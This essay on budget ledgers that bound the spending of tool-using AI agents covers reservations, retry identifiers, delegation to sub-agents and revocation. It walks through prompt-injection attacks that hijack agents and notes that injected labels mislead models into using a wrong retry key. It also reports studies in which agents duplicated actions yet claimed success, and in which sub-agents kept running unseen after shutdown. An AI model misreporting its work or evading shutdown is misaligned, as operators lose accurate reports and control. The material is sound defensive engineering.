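Both writes started from the same old balance, so the ledger shows $50 available even though the agent has overspent by $50. Zhu and Wang (2026) warn about this problem in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*: copies of a balance can agree on a plausible number after the same money has been spent through each copy.

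The enforcement point can prevent this by checking the balance and reserving the $100 in a single step that no other call can interrupt. After it does so for the first order, only $50 remains, so it refuses the second.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan reproduced the race with sub-agents that shared a budget. The version without a lock overspent in all 30 runs, while a plain counter with a lock never did. Khan designed the test to provoke the race, so it doesn't show how often the race happens with real agents, but it does show that a simple fix can work.

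A lock inside one program doesn't help if the operator runs the agent on several servers. They need a shared database, which can check and reserve in one conditional update (amounts in cents):

```
UPDATE budgets
SET    reserved = reserved + 10000
WHERE  toolset = 'orders'
AND    total - consumed - reserved >= 10000
```

If the update changes no row, the enforcement point refuses the order.

### The steps of a call

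*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) sets out a careful, detailed protocol for this. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an Internet standards body, and is not itself a standard. Schrock, who works for the company EMILIA Protocol, submitted it as an individual. According to Schrock's page in the IETF's records, no working group backs the draft, which is intended only for experimental status. Schrock's own team has tested a prototype, but nobody has built an independent version or used the protocol in production.

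Adapted to toolsets, the protocol looks like this:

```
run(call):
    toolset = toolset_of(call.tool)                # operator's list
    if call is outside the toolset's scope:        refuse
    amount = most_it_could_cost(call)              # whole cents

    in one ledger transaction:                     # reserve
        if toolset has no open budget:             refuse
        if call.id is already in the ledger:       refuse
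        if amount <= 0 or amount > per-call cap:   refuse
        if amount > total - consumed - reserved:   refuse
        reserved += amount
        record call.id, amount, deadline

    in one ledger transaction:                     # start
        reserved -= amount
        if budget has closed or deadline is past:  refuse
        consumed += amount

    send the call, with call.id                    # run
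    record "done" or "unknown" in the ledger       # settle
```

At every moment,

reserved + consumed ≤ total.

A reservation can't break this rule, because it never adds more than total − consumed − reserved. Starting a call moves an amount from one column to the other, and cancelling a reservation only lowers the sum. The rule therefore holds however many calls arrive and in whatever order. For the two $100 orders, the ledger goes through these states:

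| Event | Reserved | Consumed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the orders | $0 | $350 | $150 |
| First order reserves | $100 | $350 | $50 |
| Second order fails the check | $100 | $350 | $50 |
| First order starts | $0 | $450 | $50 |
| First order settles | $0 | $450 | $50 |

**Toolset and scope.** The toolset comes from the operator's own list because every later step depends on it. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how a similar system, CapLease, behaves when its trusted settings are wrong. With correct settings, CapLease let through none of 9,584 unsafe test cases. With tools that have side effects mislabelled as read-only, it let through 97%. After such an error, the ledger still counts correctly, but it includes calls that should have been refused.

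The scope check covers everything about the order except its price, such as whether the supplier is on the approved list. In Schrock's design, the enforcement point refuses a call when it can't decide. Schrock recommends checking scope before reserving money, so that calls that fail the check don't tie up the budget. The scope check, the reservation and the call must all use the same frozen copy of the request. Otherwise another part of the program could change the quantity from 1 to 10 after the check.

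**Maximum cost.** The amount to reserve is the most the call could cost, which for model calls means one of the estimates described earlier. Zhu and Wang add that something must stop the real charge from exceeding the reservation. If the agent reserves $100 and the supplier adds $15 for shipping, the ledger is wrong by $15. The order should state a maximum total that the supplier has agreed to respect. If nobody can enforce a maximum, Zhu and Wang don't consider a hard limit possible.

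The ledger should count whole cents. In the floating-point arithmetic that most programs use for decimals, 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 is slightly more than 0.3, so the third 10-cent lookup would exceed a 30-cent budget and be refused. Amounts must also be positive. In version 0.0.3 of *Concordat*, an agent could increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative allowance.

The operator may close the orders budget between the reservation and the call. Schrock therefore has the ledger check again that the budget is open, in the same transaction that moves the money to "consumed". If the closure comes first, the order never starts and the $100 returns to the budget's balance, but if the order starts first, the charge stands. The draft also describes an emergency freeze that stops a whole group of budgets in this way. Lifting it doesn't revive reservations made before the freeze.

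Schrock's prototype doesn't yet do all of this. It rechecks the freeze and the deadline at the start of a call, but it checks for withdrawn budgets only when it reserves. CapLease uses one ledger to determine the order of withdrawals and call starts. Xu and colleagues raced the two 50 times for each of 282 actions and found no errors.

**Run and settle.** In Schrock's draft, the ledger charges the money before the call goes out, so settling only records what happened and changes no amounts. This suits an order with a fixed price, but a model call that reserved several times its real cost would waste much of the budget. Zhu and Wang return the unused part, but only after a signed receipt from the service shows the full actual charge.

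Charging first also determines how a crash affects the budget. If the program crashes after reserving the money but before starting the call, the ledger shows that nothing went out, so the program can release the money. If it crashes after the charge but before sending the order, the budget loses $100 even though no order went out. Zhu and Wang accept that loss because the opposite sequence could leave the company with an order not charged to any budget. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted their system in 12,000 test schedules covering 12 failure points. The system never approved more calls than the budget allowed, and it produced no duplicate actions as long as the service receiving the calls could recognize a repeat.

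### When the outcome is unknown

If the supplier doesn't reply to the first order, the enforcement point can't determine whether the order never arrived, the order went through but the reply got lost, or the supplier is still working on it.

The $100 has to stay charged for as long as the order may have gone through. If it were refunded after, say, a minute, the balance would return to $150 and the agent could place another $100 order. If the supplier then completed the original, the agent would have spent $200 out of $150, the same overspend as before. A longer timeout would make this rarer but wouldn't prevent it. After a crash, *Agent libOS* likewise doesn't treat a missing reply as proof that the call failed, and leaves the call's outcome marked as unknown.

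The agent may also try the order again. Xu and colleagues ran three families of models through 10,152 tasks with uncertain outcomes, and the agents repeated an equivalent call in 39.8% of them. The share was 58% when the confirmation was lost and 46% after a timeout. Single-use permission tokens didn't help, because the agent could get a new token for the same action.

Checking whether an action went through before retrying it often prevents duplicates, but it can fail while the original request is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services such as billing, mail and software deployment. When the action had gone through and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated it in just 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, the same models duplicated the action in 56%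 of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again. Across the study, agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something, so the agent's own account usually won't reveal the problem.

Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve this without a limit on how late a request can arrive. Compare a world where the order never arrives with one where it takes effect after a delay *δ*. An agent that always finishes its task in the first world must resend the order within some time *T*. Let *λ* be the lag before a completed order shows up in the supplier's records. If

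*δ* > *T* + *λ*,

the agent has seen exactly the same things in both worlds when it decides to resend. It therefore resends in both, and in the second world the company gets two orders.

Waiting before checking works if the supplier guarantees a short limit on delays. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, a rule that waited two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

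### Retrying with the same identifier

The better solution is an *operation identifier*, which many services call an idempotency key. The enforcement point sends it with the order, and the supplier records it. If a second request arrives with the same identifier, the supplier returns the original result instead of placing another order. In Li's tests, 432 retries of late requests reused the original identifier, and none caused a duplicate. Of the 56 retries where the first attempt had no identifier, 68% caused a duplicate. In two more cases, the agent invented a new identifier for the retry, and both produced duplicates.

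A retry with the same identifier is still the same $100 order, so it needs no new reservation. The reservation step therefore refuses an identifier that is already in the ledger, and the enforcement point has to look up the existing entry and resend that order.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) shows why the model shouldn't choose the identifier. The researchers gave models a timed-out task, the correct identifier and clear rules for using it. GPT-5.6 Luna retried correctly in all 40 trials. When the researchers added a second, invalid identifier labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried correctly in only 10 and used the wrong identifier in 11. Two stronger models made no mistakes. The study covers only four invented software tasks and wordings that the researchers picked, but an injected instruction could easily include a similar label. Li recommends that the software around the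 model fix one identifier for each intended action and overwrite any that the model supplies on a retry.

To do that, the enforcement point has to recognize a retry. It can compare each new order with those whose outcome is still unknown, but the agent may phrase the same order differently the second time. In tests by Xu and colleagues, 13.9% of equivalent calls went unrecognized. The researchers reduced this to 0.9% by writing rules for each tool that specify which differences matter.

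*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) derives the identifier from the agent, the action, its contents and a block of time. This needs no stored state, but the time block can cause errors. With one-hour blocks, an order sent at 10:59 and retried at 11:01 would get two identifiers, while two identical but intentional orders at 10:05 and 10:40 would share one. CapLease avoids both errors by deriving the identifier from the ledger entry, which stays the same however late the retry comes.

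Services keep identifiers for a limited time, which is 24 hours in RetryBench's rules. A retry after that could place a second order, so the enforcement point should stop retrying before the limit and pass the case to a person.

Some services, including many mail systems, don't accept identifiers. If the agent resends a message under the original charge, two messages may go out while the ledger counts one. The enforcement point should charge the second attempt as a new call, so that the budget still limits the total even if a customer gets the message twice. For an expensive or harmful action, it should block the repeat and ask a person. Li's results support this. When a service gave agents no way to check what had happened, they asked a human operator in 87% of uncertain cases and duplicated only 13% of actions. When they could check, they duplicated around 30% because they trusted outdated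 answers.

### When a refund to the budget is safe

The enforcement point can return the $100 to the budget only with proof that the order did not go through and never will. The ledger can provide that proof if it shows a reservation but no record of the order starting, and the order's deadline has passed, because the ledger blocks any start after the deadline. Schrock allows a refund only in this case. Once a call has started, its charge stays even if nobody ever learns the outcome.

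Zhu and Wang also accept proof from the supplier, but the supplier must both confirm that it has no such order and promise to reject the order if it arrives later. Confirmation alone isn't enough, because the order may still be on its way. Few suppliers are likely to offer this promise, so most operators will end up with Schrock's stricter rule.

After a refund, the ledger keeps the identifier, so that nobody can use it to start the old order again.

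A cancelled order is different because the supplier did charge the company before refunding it. Zhu and Wang record such a reversal as a further action with its own accounting. If cancelling automatically restored the orders budget, an agent stuck in a loop of ordering and cancelling would never exhaust that budget, even though each round might incur a fee.

Under the strict rule, timeouts use up budget. If the supplier's site fails for an hour and the agent tries three different $100 orders, it uses up $300 of the day's $500, though perhaps none of the orders went through. The operator should get a list of unknown outcomes and have someone phone the supplier. If the work is urgent, a person can approve extra money for the day, which is safer than having the software treat the orders as failed.

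### Where the check and the ledger must sit

The budget arithmetic protects nothing if the agent can bypass it. Schrock rules out any other path by which the agent could produce the same effect, and Zhu and Wang assume the same in their proofs. In practice, only the enforcement point should have the supplier's password, and the agent's shell must not be able to reach that password.

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) splits enforcement between a policy engine and a gateway in front of the tool. The policy engine examines each call the model proposes and issues a signed pass if the call is acceptable. In the paper's bank transfer example, the pass is valid for one call and expires after 30 seconds. The gateway then checks the pass, including whether anyone has withdrawn it and how much of its call budget remains. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on two standard sets of injection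 tests. AgentCap also checks where each payment's recipient came from, so budgets alone don't explain this result.

The agent must not be able to write to the ledger either. The purchasing agent edits company records through a database account, and a developer might well put the ledger in the same database. One of the day's 50 record edits could then quietly change the orders total from $500 to $50,000. The ledger needs its own account, which only the enforcement point can use. Schrock also calls for protecting the ledger's backups and auditing changes by administrators.

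Every enforcement point that can spend from a budget has to use the same ledger. If the operator runs the purchasing agent on two servers, each with its own ledger and a $500 daily budget for orders, the company can lose $1,000 a day. Comparing the two ledgers at night would reveal the overspend but couldn't prevent it. Schrock's draft explicitly offers no guarantee across separate ledgers. An operator who can't share one must either let only one server place orders or describe the $500 as a limit per server.

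### When the ledger is unreachable

If the enforcement point can't reach the ledger, it should refuse new calls. If money has been reserved for a call that hasn't started, the call must not start, and the reservation stays in place until the ledger is reachable again. A call already under way can finish, because the ledger charged it beforehand. The enforcement point records the outcome later.

The alternative is to carry on with the last known balance, and Zhu and Wang prove that this can't be safe. Suppose two servers both have a recorded balance of $100, then lose contact with each other and the ledger. To stay useful on its own, each must approve a $100 order. Neither can check whether the other has already approved one, so if both receive an order, the company spends $200.

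During an outage, a server can safely spend only money that nobody else can spend. The operator could move $100 of the orders budget to each of two servers in advance and leave $300 in the central ledger, so that each server can spend its own $100 while disconnected. However, dividing the money makes it harder to use. If $150 remains and each server holds $75, neither can place a $100 order until they reconnect. For the purchasing agent, it probably makes sense to set aside a dollar or two for lookups, so that price comparisons can continue, and to let orders wait.

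The ledger takes little time, so operators have little need to cache balances for speed. CapLease's full sequence of steps averaged 0.92 milliseconds per call, and 95% of calls took no more than 1.41 milliseconds. A ledger on another machine would add the time for messages to travel there and back, but that is still short compared with the time a model takes to reply.

### Alerts and after-the-fact caps

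Many products that offer a "budget" don't reserve anything before a call. Some send an alert when spending reaches a threshold, and others add up the cost after each call and block the next one if the total is too high. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which uses the second method, acknowledges that a single expensive call can exceed the budget before later calls are blocked.

Let *c* be the most that one call can cost and *n* the number of calls that can run at once. As long as any money is left, an after-the-fact cap may let all *n* begin, so it can overspend by anything up to

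*n* × *c*.

| Method | With $150 left, five $200 orders arrive together | Overspend |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | All five go out, and so do later orders until someone steps in | $850 and rising |
| After-the-fact cap | All five go out, and the cap blocks the sixth | $850 |
| Reservation before the call | None goes out | $0 |

Khan compared reservation with after-the-fact checking on real model calls, using a cap too small for even one call. The after-the-fact version overspent in all 30 runs, while the reservation version refused to start. With a larger cap, Khan found that reservation, a simple counter and Agent Contracts performed about equally well. Reserving budget before a call matters most when single calls are expensive or many run at once, and both are true of orders.

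If a product checks its cap only after each call, an operator can still enforce a firm limit by setting the cap at total − *n* × *c*, where *n* is the number of calls that can run at once and *c* is the maximum charge per call. To keep total spending on orders within $500 when each order can be up to $200, the cap should be $300 if orders run one at a time and $100 if two can run at once. The $100 cap leaves much of the budget unused on ordinary days, so running orders one at a time is usually better.

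## Passing budgets to sub-agents

An agent can start *sub-agents* to do part of its work, and some of them need money. Suppose the purchasing agent has $150 left for orders and starts two sub-agents, one to buy paper and one to buy toner. Each requests $100.

If the operator's software moves the money, the first helper gets $100 and the purchasing agent keeps $50. The second request exceeds that $50, so the ledger refuses it. If the software instead copies the balance to each helper, the three agents each appear to have $150, or $450 in total, and each can pass its own budget check.

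### Moving the money

Schrock treats a helper's budget as something the parent buys. The ledger charges the parent first and then creates the helper's entry, preferably in the same transaction. Adapted to toolsets, the procedure looks like this:

```
delegate(parent, helper, toolset, request):
    in one ledger transaction:
        source = parent's budget for toolset
        if source is missing or closed:              refuse
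        if request.id is already in the ledger:      refuse
        if request.amount <= 0:                      refuse
        if request.amount > source.remaining:        refuse
        if request.scope is wider than source.scope: refuse
        if request.cap > source.cap:                 refuse
        if request.expires > source.expires:         refuse
        if source.depth = 0:                         refuse
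        source.consumed += request.amount
        create helper's budget for toolset:
            total = request.amount
            depth = source.depth - 1
```

The identifier prevents one payment by the parent from funding two helpers.

This keeps the whole family of agents within the original budget, however many levels there are. Let *T* be an agent's total, *s* what it spends itself, and *T*₁, *T*₂, … the totals it gives to its helpers. The ledger ensures that

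*s* + *T*₁ + *T*₂ + … ≤ *T*.

A sub-agent with no sub-agents of its own can't spend more than its total budget. Therefore, its parent and the parent's sub-agents together can't spend more than the parent's total budget, and the same argument applies at each level up to the first agent.

Combining budgets can also count the same money twice. If both helpers send their results to a third agent for review, each might pass on a reference to the same $50. Zhu and Wang point out that the reviewer then has $50, not $100. Their protocol lets an agent combine budgets only if the ledger shows that they contain different money, and it closes the old entries in the same step.

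### Narrower authority, never wider

*Attenuation* means passing on authority that can be narrower than one's own but never wider. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, applies this rule to permissions, scope, budget and end time. *DelegateGuard* (2026) adds a delegation depth that must fall with each level and refuses further delegation at zero.

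| What the parent passes on | Rule | A request to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The same tools and suppliers, or fewer | A supplier who isn't on the parent's list |
| Amount | No more than the parent has left | $100 when $50 is left |
| Per-call cap | No higher than the parent's | $250 when the parent's cap is $200 |
| Expiry | No later than the parent's | Friday, when the parent's budget ends today |
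| Depth | At least one level lower | A helper's helper, when the operator allows one level |

A helper's money should expire when its parent's daily budget resets, and it should never reset on its own. If the helper instead keeps $100 past midnight, when the purchasing agent gets a fresh $500, the two can spend $600 the next day.

A depth limit restricts how many agents run at once, each with its own model costs, and how many ancestors the ledger has to check before a call. It doesn't make the orders budget any safer, because splitting that budget already protects it.

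Scope is the hardest rule to check because a program must decide which of two descriptions is narrower. Schrock warns that a chain can pass the check at every step and still end with a wider scope. A faulty comparison might accept B as narrower than A, and C as narrower than B, even though C permits something that A doesn't. This can't happen with exact lists, because a subset of a subset is also a subset of the original, so the operator should list tools and suppliers by name.

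The ledger should refuse a request that is too wide, not trim it to fit. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime built at Amazon that works this way for both permissions and budgets. If the ledger quietly gave the toner helper $50 instead of $100, the helper might take an hour to choose a $90 order that it couldn't place.

A helper also needs its own entry for each toolset. Suppose the paper helper receives $100 for orders and nothing else, then tries to email a supplier. Its parent, the purchasing agent, has 12 messages left, but the helper has no mail budget, so the enforcement point refuses the message. The check must not fall back on the parent's entry, because an injected instruction could then make the helper use any toolset that the parent has.

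### Why attenuation isn't enough

A system can follow the attenuation rules and still let agents spend the same budget twice. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes signed tokens that list the tools an agent may use and the arguments it may give them. An agent can derive a narrower token for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. In a reply on the OAuth standards mailing list, a reader named Neil pointed out that deriving a token removes nothing, so the parent's token stays valid, and he was concerned that an agent further down the chain could reuse it.

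Giving two helpers the same tool permission, such as looking up prices, is often harmless, but if they are given the same budget, both can try to spend the last dollar. Zhu and Wang note that the Agent Identity Protocol, another token design, carries a dollar ceiling that narrows along the chain but applies to each token separately. Two helpers with $100 ceilings would each be within a parent's $150 ceiling, yet together they could spend $200. *Bounded Agents* (2026) similarly requires that six ceilings, including those on depth and computing cost, never rise along a chain. That rule compares each agent only with its parent, so a system also needs a running total across siblings. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* explicitly requires that the budgets of helpers running at the same time add up to no more than the parent has left.

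### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan's *Agent Contracts* (January 2026) puts the budget in a contract for each piece of work. The contract has seven parts: the inputs, the required output, the permitted skills and tools, the resource limits, the time limit, the criteria for success, and the conditions that end the work early. An agent can write smaller contracts for its helpers, subject to a *conservation law*. For each resource, such as tokens or web searches, all the agents together may use no more than the original budget *B*:

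*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … ≤ *B*.

Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10–15% in reserve and dividing the rest equally, by expected difficulty, or by negotiation. If the purchasing agent keeps $50 of its $500 and expects the paper job to be twice as big as the toner job, the paper helper gets $300 and the toner helper gets $150. Any unused money returns to a common pool.

The researchers ran four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two small models from 2025.

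| Experiment | Design | Main result with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 70 programming problems, with one agent writing and one reviewing | 90% fewer tokens; 52.9% solved, compared with 60.0% |
| Research | 50 topics, with three agents sharing 100,000 tokens | No allocation exceeded the parent's budget |
| Logic puzzles | 50 puzzles under three time and reasoning limits | 70% solved with the tightest limits, 86% with the loosest |
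| Crisis messages | 24 urgent writing tasks with a quality threshold | 23% fewer tokens, with no significant change in quality |

Agents with a contract used 90% fewer tokens on average than those without one (3,461 against 34,606), but the token budget can't have caused this by stopping runs. The contracted agents had a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, and their prompts told them how much they had used. The others had no token budget, up to six rounds and no such information. The mean and variance that Ye and Tan report imply that no contracted run used more than about 30,000 tokens, so the saving must have come from the limit on rounds, the prompts, or both.

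The contracts may also have reduced the number of problems the agents solved. Agents with contracts solved 37 of the 70 problems, and the others solved 42. The difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss.

The research experiment is the only one of the four that tests delegation from a parent agent to its helpers. Its perfect score applies only to the budgets the coordinator handed out. One worker used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. A 15% reserve would have been 15,000 tokens, too few to cover that 16,000-token overrun. The conservation law holds for actual spending only if the system reserves tokens before each call. Quality also varied much less between runs with contracts, but most of that difference came from a single disastrous run without one.

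### The delegation experiment

Khan reproduced the race in *Token Budgets* as part of a comparison that also included split budgets. In each version, three sub-agents tried to make one call each to Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time, under a cap measured in thousandths of a cent. A completed call cost 23 thousandths of a cent in most versions, and the safer versions had to set aside an estimated 31 thousandths before allowing a call.

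| Version | Cap | Helpers that ran | Units spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock (Python) | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock (Python) | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock (Rust) | 60 | 1 | 1, with a shorter prompt | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways (Rust) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways (Rust) | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

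Splitting the budget prevented overspending, but so did an ordinary counter with a lock. Khan set the model to answer almost identically every time, so the 30 runs are closer to one repeated demonstration than to 30 independent tests.

The fourth row shows the main drawback of splitting. Dividing the cap of 60 among three helpers gave each one 20, which is less than the estimate for one call, so none could start. With a shared counter and the same cap, one helper could run. Similarly, if the purchasing agent divides its $150 among three helpers, each gets $50 and none can place a $60 order.

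Sharing one budget entry avoids this and protects the total limit just as well, provided every sub-agent reserves money from the same ledger. But one sub-agent can then take most of the money. When Khan gave four sub-agents a common pool in Rig, they made 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls. A hijacked sub-agent could take everything. The operator should split the budget when sub-agents read untrusted pages or place orders, but can let them share it for cheap lookups. The parent agent can also wait to release money until a sub-agent has a specific order ready, so that less of it sits idle.

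### What a type system adds

Khan's split budgets rely on Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. The budget is an *affine* value, which the program can use at most once. Splitting it uses up the parent's value and produces two new ones. If later code spends the original, the compiler rejects the program.

To check this, Khan wrote three faulty versions, none of which compiled. One gave the same budget to two sub-agents, one tried to clone the budget, and one used the parent's budget after splitting it. In Python, all three mistakes could reach the live system and go unnoticed until two sub-agents happened to spend at the same time.

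The compiler's guarantee protects against programmer mistakes but does not make the spending limit stronger. A four-line counter did equally well when only one agent was running. The guarantee covers only one running program, so sub-agents on different servers still need the shared ledger. Few operators can currently use the guarantee, because none of the 21 projects in Khan's catalog is written in Rust.

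### Concordat's negative allowance

*Concordat* (October 2026) is a Python library that splits budgets when one agent hands work to another. The negative allowances that version 0.0.3 accepted show how a split can go wrong even when the program subtracts the right number. If a parent with $150 gave a helper −$100, the subtraction left the parent with

$150 − (−$100) = $250.

A test that only compared totals would have missed this, because $250 and −$100 still add up to $150. The helper can't spend a negative balance, but the parent can spend all $250. The ledger therefore has to check both that the sum is unchanged and that no balance is negative. Version 0.0.4 rejects negative amounts.

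Concordat's dollar budgets also depend on the developer's own program to report each cost in dollars, because the library counts tokens and tool calls but has no data on model prices. If the program doesn't report costs, the dollar budget never decreases. Sikaroudi, who wrote the library, tested it on whether agents obtain a customer's consent before changing a flight booking. The library did well, but the test provides little evidence about the budgets.

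### Revoking a parent's budget

Suppose the operator discovers that a supplier's page has hijacked the purchasing agent, and closes the agent's orders budget. The paper helper still holds $100. Schrock's draft requires every budget to state in advance whether closing it also stops the helpers below. Under *direct* revocation, the purchasing agent can't place orders or fund more helpers, but the paper helper keeps its money. Under *cascade* revocation, no helper at any level below the purchasing agent can start a new order either. The ledger rejects a budget that doesn't state which type applies.

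Cascade is the better default for agents, because a hijacked parent may have written its helpers' instructions. Direct revocation suits a parent whose own job has ended while its helpers still have legitimate work. Neither mode gives a revoked agent time to finish up, so if a helper needs money to cancel half-finished orders, someone has to approve a separate budget.

To make cascade revocation immediate, the ledger must check every ancestor when a helper reserves money and again when the call starts. This works only if the helper and all its ancestors use the same ledger. A revocation may reach an offline helper late, so *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends short-lived grants for risky tools and a stated maximum delay. With a one-hour expiry, the paper helper could misuse its $100 for at most an hour.

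Closing the budgets doesn't stop the sub-agents from running, and stopping their parent may not either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that continue unseen after someone shuts down their parent. L3M prevents this by retiring an agent together with all the sub-agents below it, starting at the lowest level.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns that a cascade may cut off agents that also work for someone else, yet miss a message or reservation that has already gone outside the agent family. If the toner helper also buys for another department, the operator should cut off only the money that came from the purchasing agent, which is possible when the ledger has separate entries for each source.

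The last decision is how much unspent money to return to the parent. Zhu and Wang give the case of a coordinator that may make two paid calls and gives one to each of two workers. Worker B makes its call. Worker A sends a payment but gets no reply, so the coordinator assumes that A has died, takes back its allowance and gives it to B. B uses it for a second call, and then A's payment goes through, so the workers have made three payments when they were authorized to make only two.

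The ledger should therefore close the helper's budget first, then return only what the helper hasn't spent or committed. If the paper helper has started a $60 order whose outcome is unknown, the ledger returns $40.

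## How much damage a bad call can still do

Once every call has to go through the ledger, the operator can use the budget file alone to calculate the most harm, as measured by the budgets, that an attacker or a faulty loop could do to the company. That limit holds however badly the model behaves. But one message or edit can do far more harm than its share of a budget suggests.

### The bound

The basic rule limits the cost of one bad call to min(*c*, *B* − *u*), where *B* is the budget per period, *c* is the per-call cap and *u* is the amount already used. For the purchasing agent's orders, that limit is $200 at the start of the day and $60 once the agent has spent $440.

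Now suppose an attacker controls every call to the toolset. The ledger keeps spending within *B* in each period, so the attacker can take what remains of the current period's budget and all of each later one. If the attack touches *k* periods, the loss is at most

(*B* − *u*) + (*k* − 1) × *B* ≤ *k* × *B*.

If the budget resets at fixed times, an attack lasting *D* can overlap up to ⌈*D*/*P*⌉ + 1 periods of length *P*. An attack on the orders toolset that spans midnight can therefore take two days' budgets, or $1,000. One that nobody notices for 72 hours can overlap four days and take $2,000. Adding a weekly budget of $1,500 would limit that loss to $1,500, unless the attack also spans the weekly reset.

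If the attacker controls several toolsets, the operator adds up their losses, with separate totals for dollars, messages and edits. A toolset without a budget adds nothing because the system refuses its calls. Sub-agents add nothing either, because they draw on their parent's budget.

Muruaga proves a related result in *Bounded Agents* for harms that have no price. The operator gives each resource a damage rating from 0 to 1 and gives the agent a total damage budget. What an agent can reach is then

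{ *r* in its scope : damage(*r*) ≤ budget − damage already done }.

A sub-agent's scope can only be narrower than its parent's, so it can never reach a resource that its parent couldn't. It also inherits the damage already counted against the parent. An attacker who hijacks a sub-agent is therefore limited to what that sub-agent is allowed to do. However, this protection depends on how accurately the operator rates each resource. If the operator rates a customer database at 0.1 when losing it would close the company, the database will be poorly protected even though the arithmetic is correct.

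### One wallet compared with separate budgets

The purchasing agent has $540 a day to spend, $40 on lookups and $500 on orders. Suppose the company had instead put the $540 in one wallet that any tool could use, with no per-call caps.

| What goes wrong | Most it can cost with one $540 wallet | Most it can cost with separate budgets |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker or a loop takes over the lookup tool | $540 | $40 |
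| An injected instruction issues a refund | $540 | $0 |
| An injected instruction places orders | $540 | $500 |
| The order attack spans midnight | $1,080 | $1,000 |
| An attacker controls every toolset for a day | $540, plus unlimited messages and edits | $540, plus 20 messages and 50 edits |

Separate budgets make the most difference in the first two rows. With one wallet, a lookup loop could make 5,400 lookups and leave the agent no money for orders. Separate budgets stop the loop after 400 lookups, so the agent can still place the day's orders.

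The last row is less encouraging because the dollar totals are the same. It is also the row to plan for in an attack, because an injected instruction takes over the model, which can call every toolset the agent has. Separate budgets still limit where the money can go. With one wallet, the attacker could refund all $540 to a stranger's card, whereas separate budgets allow at most $40 to go to the data service and $500 to suppliers on the approved list. The company can also cancel a supplier order that hasn't shipped.

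### When the bound holds

The budget fails to limit the damage if a call can bypass the enforcement point, if the ledger records less than the call uses, or if the budget measures something other than the harm.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) requires both tool calls and reads of untrusted sources to go through the enforcement point. An agent with an unmonitored browser doesn't meet this requirement. If the purchasing agent's shell could read the payment processor's key, the agent could lose as much money through refunds as the processor allowed, despite the $0 in the table.

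If the system charges the budget less than an action really costs, the most the agent can spend rises in proportion. For example, uncounted shipping charges of 15% would let the agent spend $575 a day from a $500 budget. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) deals with this by writing a maximum cost into the token that permits each action. If a later check finds that the action would cost more than the maximum, the token no longer permits it, and the system has to get a new quote, fall back on a safe default or ask a person.

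Recording a call's cost late can do as much damage as not recording it at all. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud logs a call within minutes, but that the call's cost appears in the billing data about a day later. Amazon's automatic budget actions also run only after the budget figures refresh. InfoQ cites a practitioner who says a thief with a stolen key could run up an entire $14,000 bill before such an action took effect.

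A ledger that reserves money before it is spent can stop a runaway agent. Microsoft's argument that a budget cap can't do this is true of the monthly caps it has in mind, which take effect only after the money is spent.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from the security company Mandiant, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop with no attacker involved. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, costing about $50,000, or roughly $3.33 per call. A $500 budget with reservations would have stopped it after about 150 calls, in well under a minute, whereas a limit relying on cost data that arrived a day late would have allowed more than $1 million at the same pace.

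### Harm from calls within the budget

If one call can do at most *h* damage, then *N* calls can do at most *N* × *h*. The per-call cap on orders sets *h* at $200. The harm from a message has no such limit, because a single message can contain a password or a customer list, so reducing *N* doesn't usefully limit the harm.

Dongol proves this for a small formal model of an agent, using the proof checker Isabelle/HOL. The agent counts as secure if injected instructions don't let an attacker learn anything that the same agent would never reveal if its model ignored them. In one example, the agent has a budget of one message and plans to read an email and reply with the user's calendar. The email contains an instruction to send a private reset code as well. The model sends the attacker the code first, which uses up the budget, so the enforcement point refuses the legitimate reply.

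Reversing the order makes the agent secure, because if it sends the calendar before it reads anything untrusted, the budget is at zero when the injected instruction arrives. Dongol therefore advises spending budgets before untrusted content comes in. The purchasing agent could send its routine mail and close the mail toolset before opening any supplier's page, although it then couldn't write to a supplier about what it had read. The proof also assumes that the agent fixes its plan in advance, so it doesn't cover agents whose models choose each call as they go. Most purchasing agents probably work that way.

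Having a person approve the use of the mail tool doesn't solve the problem. Dongol points out that such an approval is a budget of one call, which the injected call can use first. Approving the exact message works much better, because the agent can then send nothing else. But an attacker who can see exactly when messages go out might still learn whether a secret matches the approved text.

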